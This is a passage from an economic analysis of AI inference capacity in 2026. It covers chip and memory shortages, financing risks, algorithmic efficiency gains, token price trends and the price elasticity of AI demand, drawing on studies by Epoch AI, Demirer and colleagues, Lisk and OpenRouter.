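*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combines chip sales with an index of how well chips run inference. It finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips explain most of the difference. Agents work with long inputs, for which memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from memory, often matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips grows 4.1-fold a year and their arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold. Li expects growth in agent capacity to slow, because operators can replace old chips with much better ones only once per generation.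 After that, their capacity grows mostly with the number of chips they buy.

### The case for a compute crunch

In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), Epoch AI asked whether the world's chips could keep up with demand for large models. The Nvidia chips of the two latest types sold by the end of 2025 made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculated that if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, they could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000.

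Actual use was lower. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens per second, probably including input as well as output. The chips could have served all of these tokens with a model as large as Kimi K2.6 if the inputs were short or medium in length.

Epoch AI finds a shortage when it extrapolates from the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which comes to about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the around 14 million software engineers worldwide who use AI every day all used it as intensively as people at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper figure is eight times what the chips could produce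 with the longest inputs. Token use was also growing much faster than capacity.

Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. It doesn't know the average size of the models behind the token counts, and prices changed over the period, so the growth doesn't show how demand for large models would have changed at constant prices. The analysis also leaves out improvements in efficiency. These can raise demand for models of a given size by making them more useful, or reduce that demand by letting smaller models do the same job.

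Epoch AI also simplified by treating every request as a single exchange, in which the chips process the whole input from scratch. This probably makes long sessions look too expensive. In a real coding session, caching spares the chips much of that work, although they still have to store the cached data and fetch it for every token. The figure of 500 million tokens per second is therefore likely too low for agents.

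Li's estimate also narrows the gap. With tenfold growth in demand and an elasticity of one, 4.6-fold growth in capacity would require a 2.2-fold price rise, instead of the 2.9-fold rise calculated earlier. But the average token price fell by about half, so either demand for large models grew much more slowly than token counts suggest, or software increased the output of each chip far more than these estimates allow for.

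Epoch AI predicted that tokens from large models would become more expensive while everyday users moved to smaller ones. The predicted price increase happened at the very top of the market, but not for most buyers. Tunguz reports that Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model at the time, launched at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 5.

Even so, signs of a shortage persisted into November. Patience cites a survey by Futurum, a research firm, in which 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Not all of this reflects a lack of computing power, because a plan allowance can stop a customer even when the provider has spare chips. But the large difference between Claude and its rivals is consistent with Anthropic having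 less capacity relative to demand.

### High rents pay for new chips

High chip rents attract investment. An H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out. At the $1.70 an hour it rented for in October 2025, a chip in constant use would have taken 27 months to earn that back, not counting the cost of servers, buildings and power. At November 2026's $2.95, it would take 16 months. A company that can get chips and a site with enough power to run them therefore has a strong reason to buy more, and the extra supply eventually brings rents down.

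Chip prices are unstable because new factories take years to build. Manufacturers decide to build when prices are high, but the factories often open at about the same time, and prices collapse. The memory industry has gone through this so often that only three significant producers remain, down from more than 20 in the 1990s. According to CNAS, customers who feared shortages after the pandemic ordered more chips than they needed, and manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with idle factories and heavy losses.

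That experience explains much of the present shortage. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. TSMC also reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple at lower prices than AI companies would pay. Wei has said he is "very nervous" about whether the demand is real. His caution looks reasonable now that some AI start-ups have capacity to spare.

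Manufacturers are now expanding, and some of the extra supply comes from outside Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 as in the previous quarter. Much of today's spending will only add computing capacity later. Dylan Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the whole supply chain was investing about $1 trillion a year, part of it to prepare for later years.

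According to Phillips, the largest US cloud companies are on track to spend $800 billion on capital projects in 2026, and Goldman Sachs forecasts $1.1 trillion for 2027, about 38% more. Epoch AI estimates that each dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance every year. If chips' share of the spending stays the same, these figures imply that the companies will add about twice as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026. That would be slower than the recent 2.5-fold growth, and expensive memory could slow it further by keeping chip prices high.

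### When lenders take fright

Until recently the big cloud companies could pay for most of this out of their profits. According to *AI data centers*, Epoch AI calculated in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, issue shares or run down their reserves. Private lenders have also provided money. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) reports that in June a group including the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced a platform to raise about $35 billion and provide Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of computing capacity.

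Lenders need to believe that AI companies will earn enough from tokens to pay for the chips. If token prices fall faster than use grows, revenue falls short and borrowing becomes more expensive, so companies build less. A few years later there are fewer chips than there otherwise would be, so chip rents may rise again. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley identified up to $300 billion of bonds that could be at risk if token prices don't hold up. The bonds finance smaller cloud companies, some of which borrowed to build data centres before they had tenants.

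Hoffman (2026) wrote in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* that lenders' fear and exasperation were "sharpening noticeably" in October. By mid-November CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 15%, according to Patience. By then Nvidia had announced that it would support such companies more selectively, committing only once they had their own financing and working capacity. At 15%, the annual interest on a $34,000 chip is $5,100, or 58 cents for every hour of the year. Borrowing costs can therefore affect the price of inference more than three times as much as electricity costs.

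Some of the capacity that Anthropic is counting on depends on these suppliers. Patience reports that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline for a lease, and that up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale depends on financing that nobody has found yet. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that, in total, $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can be terminated or depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. Only $4.3 billion of that is due by the end of September 2027, so if the suppliers fail to raise the money, Anthropic will be short of chips mostly in 2028 and later.

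A financial scare would also leave existing chips running. Once someone has paid for a chip, they have reason to keep it on as long as the rent covers electricity, staff and repairs, which together cost a small fraction of today's rents. If a cloud company goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell the chips to someone who will rent them out more cheaply. A crash would therefore probably make inference cheaper at first and cause a shortage only later, if demand was still growing.

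*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argued in August that Anthropic's expansion suggests money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The company's November stock market listing, which raised about $81 billion, supports this in Anthropic's case. Lenders' caution has mainly hurt smaller cloud companies. It isn't clear how much of that caution comes from falling token prices, since those companies also have a lot of debt. If the smaller companies build less, Google, Amazon and Microsoft will own a larger share of the capacity and have more power over its price.

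### Which limits could last for years

Memory is the most likely to stay scarce. Each new generation of AI chips needs more of it, agents fill it with cached text, and factories that memory makers start now will take years to reach full production. Even if the 2030 estimate is too pessimistic, a shortage lasting through 2027 seems very likely. The shortage of advanced logic chips should ease somewhat sooner, but given the bookings for TSMC's newest lines, plentiful supply before 2028 seems unlikely. Buyers expect much the same. According to Tunguz, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that he expected the company to be short of capacity in 2027 too, and called the demand it already had for 2028 "striking".

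Power shortages will last for years in some regions, but they should have less effect on the total number of running chips, because developers can move to places with spare capacity or generate their own electricity. Turbine and transformer makers will also eventually catch up with demand. Local opposition is harder to predict. An operator can get a turbine by outbidding other buyers, but money won't always persuade a county that has seen what happened in Memphis, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many counties will refuse.

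## How quickly does efficiency undo a price rise?

Memory and advanced chips will probably stay scarce through 2027, but the cost of AI work also depends on how much computing it needs, which keeps falling. Algorithmic efficiency means getting the same model performance from less computation, through better models or better serving software. If a task needs a third as much computing after a year, chip rents have to triple in that year for the task to cost the same.

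### Where the savings come from

The cost of serving a model depends most on how many parameters it uses per token, according to a LessWrong post by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech. In Erdil's formula, the times for fetching parameters and for arithmetic are both proportional to the number of parameters, so a model half the size costs about half as much to run.

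Small models have improved quickly, partly because developers now train them for longer and on better data. According to Epoch AI's price data, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when it came out in March 2023, and it scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million tokens.

Many small models train on the outputs of a larger model, a method called distillation. The developer pays once for the large model to write the training examples, then saves money on every token the small model serves. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that outsiders can also distill open-weight models.

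A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token. A small part of the network, called the router, chooses which groups of parameters, called experts, process the token. Du gives the example of a model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which cuts the arithmetic about 18-fold. Memory traffic falls much less, because the requests in a large batch use different experts and the chips have to fetch nearly all of them. With 671 billion parameters in the fetching term of Erdil's formula and 37 billion in the arithmetic term, the best batch size on an H100 rises from about 300 requests to about 5,400. Sparse models are therefore cheapest to run for providers with enough traffic to fill large batches.

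Lower-precision arithmetic reduces both data movement and computing time. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two halves the data the chip has to fetch, and recent chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. Rounding errors can make answers worse if a developer lowers the precision too far.

Caching lets a provider skip the prefill stage for text it has already processed, but only if the new request begins with the same tokens as the old one. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) explains that the company's agent software therefore adds new messages only at the end of the history and always lists the available tools in the same order. If anything near the beginning changed, the chips would have to reprocess everything after it.

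Speculative decoding speeds up the output stage. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass. It keeps those before the first mistake and adds one token of its own. If the draft model predicts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being right when the previous ones were, a pass yields an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens instead of one. The extra checking adds little time when the processing cores would otherwise be waiting for parameters. With a very large batch, the cores are already busy, so wrong predictions waste time and the gain shrinks.

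Better kernels, the programs that run a model's calculations on the chip, move less data and leave the cores idle less often. They bring a service's actual speed closer to the chip's advertised speed, but cannot raise it beyond that.

Newer chips lower the cost of a token, and they are the main reason for Li's finding that agent capacity grows faster than raw computing power. Part of the higher rent for a Blackwell chip therefore pays for extra output.

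### Measuring the fall in price

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how much it costs to reach a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. They collected prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on the benchmark. They then used a regression to separate the effect of time on cost from the effect of score. Their main analysis left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both cost and score, since a buyer who cared only about cost and score would ignore it.

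| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software engineering estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its interval is wide enough to include a price increase. This uncertainty matters because the heaviest users spend mostly on coding.

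Gundlach and colleagues estimated algorithmic efficiency from the prices of open-weight models. Anyone can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. On the science and mathematics tests, prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware costs fall 30% a year, which leaves a roughly threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year gives almost the same result.

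In 2025 Epoch AI found much faster declines, between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across six benchmarks, but warned that the fastest had happened within the previous year and might not last. In September 2026 it put the annual decline at 13-fold.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that the price of a token of constant quality on OpenRouter fell 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold, between February 2024 and October 2026. To hold quality constant, it estimates how a model's price depends on its capability, speed and other features, giving more weight to models with more traffic.

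The fall came from new models that offered more capability for the money, with almost no contribution from price cuts. Weighted by use, the list prices of models already on the market rose about 11% a year. Buyers on OpenRouter move to new models quickly, since they can switch by changing a single string of text, and a typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. A bank that has spent months validating one model will move more slowly, and it gets little of the saving until it switches.

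*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar method on list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that the price of constant capability fell by only 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the price didn't fall.

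The estimates vary widely partly because Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest models that reach a given score, while Zhu, like Zhang and colleagues, measures how price relates to capability across the whole market, including expensive models. Zhu also gives every model equal weight. In a test on 56 models in 2025, weighting them by use raised the estimated annual price decline from 86% to 95%, so weighting may explain part of the gap between Zhu's result and that of Zhang and colleagues.

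Epoch AI's 2025 figures are high partly because they are prices per token. Recent models often reason at length before answering, so the cost of an answer falls more slowly than the price of a token. The figures also include 2023, when the market was new and prices were far above cost. The rate of decline also depends on the score chosen, because an expensive model is usually the first to reach a high score and cheaper ones catch up within months. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

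### How much delay a price rise buys

Suppose the constant-capability price falls by a factor of r each year, and a shortage suddenly multiplies it by k. After t years the price is k × r^(−t) times what it was before the shortage. It is back at its old level when this equals one, which gives

t = ln k ÷ ln r

| Rate used | r | Time to undo a doubling | Time to undo a tripling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
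| Zhu, whole market | 1.7 | 16 months | 26 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | 3 | 7.6 months | 12 months |
| Zhang and colleagues, weighted by use | 3.4 | 6.7 months | 10.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end for all causes | 5 | 5.2 months | 8.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high end for all causes | 10 | 3.6 months | 5.7 months |

For a jump in chip rents, r = 3 is probably the best choice, because the higher rates partly reflect hardware getting cheaper, which a chip shortage interrupts.

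Without the shortage, the price would have kept falling during those months, so buyers stay 7.6 months behind even after the price returns to its old level. They catch up only if chip rents fall again. If a business would start using AI for a job once the job costs 10 cents, a doubling of the price delays that start by 7.6 months.

Doubling the chip rent usually less than doubles the token price. If chips account for half of the token price and the provider passes on only its extra cost, the price rises by 50%. At r = 3, efficiency gains would undo that rise in 4.4 months.

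If chip rents keep rising by a factor of g every year and providers pass on the full increase, the cost of a fixed task changes by a factor of g ÷ r each year. When efficiency triples every year (r = 3), rents have to more than triple every year to make the task more expensive. Blackwell rents rose faster than that for a while in 2026, roughly tripling in nine months. But to cancel two years of threefold efficiency gains, a chip that rented for $2.75 an hour in February 2026 would have to rent for about $25 an hour in February 2028. Dwarkesh Patel's estimate for an H100 that could run a human-level AI engineer works out at more than $28 an hour, so such rents are conceivable, but only if AI becomes that valuable.

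Slower increases can still cause a long delay. If rents rose 50% a year for three years, the cost of a fixed task would still halve every year, but by the end it would be 13 months behind where it would have been with stable rents. Most buyers would not notice the delay, because prices would be falling throughout.

### OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026

On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the prices of two of its three GPT-5.6 models. Luna, the cheapest, dropped by 80%, and Terra, the mid-range model, by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the new prices, and the old ones can be calculated from the percentage cuts.

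| Price per million tokens | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luna, input | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Luna, output | $6.00 | $1.20 |
| Terra, input | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Terra, output | $15.00 | $12.00 |

The price of Sol, the most capable of the three, stayed the same. OpenAI also introduced a fast mode that runs Sol up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. Subscription fees didn't change, but work done with Luna or Terra now used less of a subscriber's allowance.

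OpenAI attributed the cuts to more efficient serving and said that Sol had done much of the work, while engineers ran the overall process. Sol rewrote production kernels, which together with other kernel improvements lowered the cost of serving by 20%. It also ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model for speculative decoding and supervised the training, stepping in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. This work made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Sol also analysed customer traffic to find overloaded and idle machines, and searched for the best serving settings for each type of workload. Engineers had previously relied on rules of thumb for these settings because there were too many combinations to test systematically.

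If the two measured gains are separate, together they lower the cost of a token by about 30%, far less than Luna's 80% price cut. Better load balancing may explain some of the difference, since OpenAI says it "dramatically reduced" costs but gives no figure. But Sol's price didn't change, even though at least one of the measured gains was to Sol.

Competition probably explains much of the rest. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* notes that the cuts came only three weeks after the models launched, though such cuts often take months, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. The software developer Willison (2026) points out in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* that Luna's input price had matched that of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model at the time, but was now a fifth of it. He immediately moved one of his websites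 from a Google model to Luna.

Sol's part in the work matters more to the price brake than the size of the cuts does. A shortage already gives companies a stronger reason to save computing, because a 20% saving is worth twice as much when chip rents double. If models can do the engineering, companies can also look for many more savings at once, and r rises as models improve. If r rose from 3 to 5, the delay caused by a doubling in price would fall from 7.6 months to 5.2. The brake would then weaken as models became more capable, which is probably when overseers would most need the extra time.

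There isn't much evidence of such an acceleration yet. OpenAI says its ability to improve efficiency is accelerating, but it doesn't publish measurements over time that would show this. The two measured gains together raise output per chip about 1.44-fold. To sustain threefold annual gains through serving software alone, a company would need another improvement of that size every four months, and OpenAI doesn't say how long these two took.

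### Why tokens got cheaper while chip rents rose

Between late August and late November 2026, B200 rents rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. If Anthropic had paid market rents for all its chips and kept the same markup, it would have needed 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip-hour as three months earlier. If efficiency triples every year, it improves only 1.3-fold in three months, and even if it rises tenfold every year, it improves only 1.8-fold.

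Long contracts explain part of the gap. But even if Anthropic's chip costs hadn't risen, output per chip-hour would have had to double.

Another part comes from customers buying more cached input, which agents use when they reread their history. Cached input takes little computing, so the same chips yield more billable tokens and the average price falls. Anthropic also cut the price of cached input by 60% in September, which lowered the average further.

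Until 2026, buyers' choices mostly kept the average price up. Zhang and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter fell only 17% a year, while the price of a given level of quality fell 71%, because buyers spent most of the savings on better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price stayed roughly constant up to late 2025. The sharp fall in average prices during 2026 is therefore partly due to a change in buying habits. Zhu's work supports this, as it found no decline in the list price of a given level of capability between January and July.

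It is less clear whether margins have shrunk. Phillips attributes cheaper tokens to open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that the industry's losses are growing. But Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), an investor's article that cites SemiAnalysis, reports that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from about 38% to about 70% in a year. Both can be right, because Phillips includes the cost of creating AI, while the inference margin includes only the cost of running it.

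At a margin of 70%, Anthropic spends 30 cents on serving for every dollar of revenue. If its cost per token had stayed the same while its price fell 49%, its margin would still have been 41%. So it could have made the autumn's price cuts without new efficiency gains, by giving up part of the profit from earlier ones. The margin figure is second-hand, and nobody outside the company knows how its serving costs changed in the autumn. But this would explain how token prices could fall so fast while chips became more expensive. Efficiency gains would have lowered costs over the previous year, and competition would then have forced prices down.

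The flat prices that Zhu found for early 2026, when chip rents were rising, are the best evidence that a shortage can hold prices up. If the price of a fixed level of capability had kept falling at its 2025 pace, it would have dropped about another 40% by July. But most of the 2025 decline came in a few sudden drops, so seven months without one could be chance, and the error ranges for the two periods overlap. The data also end too early to include OpenAI's price cuts of 30 July.

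### Why a price rise could last longer

The estimates treat models with the same benchmark score as interchangeable, but buyers don't. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar scores, yet consistently accounted for less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Some customers evidently get something from the expensive models that the benchmarks don't measure. For them, a cheap model with the same score doesn't undo a price rise.

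Benchmark scores can also overstate progress if test questions leak into training data. Zhu found signs of this in six of the nine main benchmarks that could be checked. Leaving out those six reduced the estimated annual price decline from 40% to 29%. Zhu also couldn't establish that the price of a completed task had fallen. This test was weak because it used token counts from the summer of 2026 even for earlier months.

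Efficiency also hasn't made the best model cheaper to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. Someone who always wants the best model therefore pays more each year, even without a chip shortage.

Each new capability gets cheaper quickly once it exists, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues. If its cost falls 31-fold a year, as in the highest range of GPQA scores, doubling the price delays its spread by only 2.4 months. OpenAI says Luna matches the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, which would be a 17-fold decline and a delay of 2.9 months. Higher prices therefore seem to delay new capabilities least, even though these matter most for the oversight window.

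Some prices may be too low to last. DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in late May. *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites an unnamed industry insider who said DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity needed to generate the tokens. That may be an exaggeration, or true only of cached input. Electricity typically costs 3% to 7% as much as renting the chip, so if prices covered only electricity, someone other than the customer would have to pay for nearly all of the hardware. If a provider charged only a twentieth of its chip costs and then lost its backing, it would have to raise prices twentyfold to cover them, and efficiency gains of threefold a year would take almost three years to undo that rise.

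Efficiency gains could slow. In their LessWrong post, Gundlach and colleagues note that competition can lower prices only until they reach the cost of serving, and that the steepest declines had already begun to level off. A chip shortage could also hold back research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a breakdown of the 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, in which changes whose benefit depends on scale account for a factor of 2,700 and changes that help at any scale account for a factor of only about 2.6. If future gains depend on scale to the same degree, companies that can't get enough chips to train larger models will also find fewer ways to make inference cheaper, and a price rise will take longer to undo.

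## How much less AI do buyers use when it costs more?

If buyers cut back when prices rise, even an increase that efficiency gains reverse within a year would slow the spread of AI while it lasted. Published figures for AI imply price elasticities from almost zero to nearly two, largely because they measure different things. None directly measures how total AI use responds when every seller raises prices, and the size of the slowdown depends on that response.

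### Why elasticity is hard to measure

The cleanest test would be to charge randomly chosen customers more for the same model and measure how many fewer tokens they bought. Public studies have to rely on prices that sellers set for their own reasons. This makes the effect of price hard to separate from the effect of quality, because better models cost more and often sell more too.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Midha et al., 2026) compared the price and use of models on OpenRouter, using data on 100 trillion tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1.96 per million tokens, 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet it handled about 50% more tokens. Qwen 2 7B cost 5 cents and hardly anyone used it. Across all models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, which would be an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index report found a similar pattern among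 the company's API customers, whose most common tasks tended to cost more than rarer ones.

Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that demand is inelastic, but their comparison doesn't show how usage would change if Claude itself became more expensive. The same method applied to restaurants would suggest that diners don't mind high prices, because good restaurants are both expensive and full.

Growth in AI use also makes the effect of price hard to measure. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) reports that weekly token use on OpenRouter tripled between August 2025 and February 2026. Any price change during those months therefore coincided with a large increase in use that had mostly other causes. The web-hosting company Vercel runs a gateway that connects apps to many models. In May 2026, its customers paid almost 20% more per token than in April and used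 20% more tokens. Without accounting for growth, these figures would suggest that higher prices lead people to buy more AI.

Sellers also rarely change the price of an existing model. In Lisk's data, such changes account for only 0.02% of the variation in price, and the rest comes from differences between models. Economists therefore have very little data for comparing use of the same model at different prices.

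### Switching sellers versus using less AI

Suppose a company that hosts an open-weight model raises its price by 10% and loses 11% of its sales. Its elasticity is 1.1. If eight of every 11 lost tokens go to other hosts, AI use has fallen by only three tokens for every hundred the company used to sell. If all hosts raise their prices by 10% at once, nobody gains by switching, and each host loses only those three. The elasticity for the whole market is therefore about 0.3. When the sellers are alike, the general rule is:

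market elasticity = one seller's elasticity × (1 − share of its lost sales that go to rivals)

A chip shortage raises costs for nearly every seller, so the relevant elasticity is that of the whole market. Nearly all the estimates are for single sellers or groups of models, and they overstate how much total use would fall because they count sales that move to rivals as lost. Nobody has measured the share of lost sales that goes to rivals well, but it is probably high on OpenRouter, where customers can change models in seconds.

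### What the OpenRouter studies found

Demirer and colleagues avoided the quality problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. These companies sell essentially the same product, but some charge much more. Closed models didn't allow this comparison because they cost nearly the same wherever customers buy them.

The data contain 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one host on one day. Demirer and colleagues first allowed for speed, delay and maximum input length, but not for differences between models, and got an elasticity of 0.55. This figure has the restaurant problem. When they also allowed for those differences, the elasticity rose to 1.08. Their preferred version adds lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, and gives 1.11. The standard error is 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 1.5.

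Some of this price sensitivity arises because OpenRouter lets customers use an algorithm that chooses a host based partly on price. A host that raises its price can therefore lose traffic without any customer noticing. The estimate also excludes closed models, which handle most of the tokens.

Demirer and colleagues argue that if the elasticity for a single host is only just above one, the elasticity for the whole market must be well below one. Cheaper tokens would then reduce total spending, contrary to the Jevons effect. They limit this conclusion to the short run, because companies take time to decide whether and how to use AI. A price change that lasts for years could affect use much more than one that lasts for weeks.

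In the abstract of their December 2025 working paper, they presented this as one of six main findings and called the elasticities preliminary. The abstract of the 2026 version, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, lists four findings and mentions neither elasticities nor the Jevons effect. The estimate is a weak basis for a forecast, although leaving it out of the later abstract isn't a retraction.

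Lisk included closed models. He sorted the models into 20 products, each made up of one developer's flagship, mid-range or cheap models, and followed them for 27 weeks. A product's average price moves much more than the price of a single model, but it also falls when customers switch to a cheaper model within the product. To separate cause from effect, Lisk used only the price changes he could predict from the number and quality of competing products.

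His main estimate is 0.78, which relies on a guess that the whole market, including potential customers who don't use OpenRouter, is twice as large as OpenRouter's traffic. The estimate rises to 1.10 if the market is 1.5 times as large as that traffic, and to 1.21 if it is 2.5 times as large. At three times, the method no longer works.

Lisk's finding about which products customers switch to is more reliable. When a closed product becomes 10% more expensive, use of another closed product rises by about 1.3% on average, while use of an open-weight product rises by less than 0.1%. Most customers who leave one closed model evidently choose another. If a shortage raised the prices of all closed models, their users wouldn't necessarily switch to open ones, even though open models cost far less.

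Both studies estimate an elasticity of about one for a single product. The elasticity for the whole market is probably well below one in the first months after a price rise.

### The discount test of summer 2026

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes unusually large price cuts on its platform. Customers got 50% off OpenAI's Luna and Terra models from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenAI also cut its list prices on 30 July, which brought the total discount to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. Sol stayed at full price and served as a comparison.

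The elasticity in the table is the logarithm of the increase in use divided by the logarithm of the fall in price. The calculation uses the full discounts and ignores the first three days, when the discounts were smaller.

| Model | Price compared with before | Daily tokens compared with before | Implied elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luna | one tenth | 13.8 times | 1.1 |
| Terra | two fifths | 5.6 times | 1.9 |
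| Sol | unchanged | 1.1 times | none |

At these elasticities, customers spent more on both models even though each token cost much less. Spending rose by about 38% on Luna and more than doubled on Terra. Taken alone, this looks like a strong Jevons effect.

But all three models had launched on 9 July, so the period before the discount includes the first days after launch, when most customers hadn't tried them yet. Sol was equally new and grew little, which suggests that novelty explains only part of the increase. Still, a cheap model for bulk work may gain users at a different pace from a flagship.

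When OpenRouter's discount ended on 14 August, the price of Terra and Luna doubled, but over the next six days customers used 38% more tokens per day on the two models than during the discount. Only about a third of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models came back in those six days, so a few large accounts must have grown a lot. Large developers probably tested the models during the discount and then moved real work to them. Six days is a short period, but the increase shows how easily growth can hide the effect of even a doubling in price.

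It is also unclear how much of the extra use was for new work. Luna and Terra's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three quarters of that gain came from other developers' share. OpenRouter takes this to mean that the discounts mainly hurt OpenAI's competitors. But those competitors started with about 93% of the tokens, so their share would have fallen even if every additional Luna and Terra token had been for new work.

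Total traffic is a better guide to how price affects AI use. OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, so OpenRouter's total grew by about 15% at most. The total would have grown by about 12% over the same interval at the pace Lisk measured the previous autumn and winter, so little of its growth could have come from new use. Most of OpenAI's increase probably came from customers who gave Luna or Terra work that they would otherwise have given to another model. The elasticities of 1.1 and 1.9 therefore mostly show how readily developers switch models, and are weak evidence of how much less AI people would use if all models became more expensive.

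### Do lower prices raise total spending?

The best-known argument for the Jevons effect in AI compares prices with total spending. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action".

But spending can also rise for other reasons. According to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Over most of that period, the average price per token on OpenRouter hardly changed, though the price of a given level of quality fell by a factor of about 3.4 a year, according to Zhang and colleagues. For that fall alone to raise spending 13-fold, the elasticity would have to be about 3, far above any of the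 estimates. Much of the increase must have come from models that could do jobs no earlier model could do at any price, especially long coding jobs.

Lower prices also appear to explain little of the growth in Anthropic's usage. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. Price reductions on new model versions and contract discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million. The same usage would have brought in $17.6 billion at the old prices, so the average price fell by about 3.4%. Even at an elasticity of 2, this would have increased usage by only about 7%, while usage measured at the old prices grew by 52%. The $600 million may not include everything that made tokens cheaper, such as more caching, but the gap between 7% and 52% is too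 large for that to matter much.

Aubakirova and colleagues see some evidence of a Jevons effect among cheap, capable models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which developers built into many products as prices fell. They didn't test whether low prices caused that use, but it's plausible, because a feature that runs every time someone opens an app only makes sense if each run costs almost nothing. Developers need months to build such features, which fits Demirer and colleagues' view that the long-run elasticity is higher.

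### Two months of flat spending

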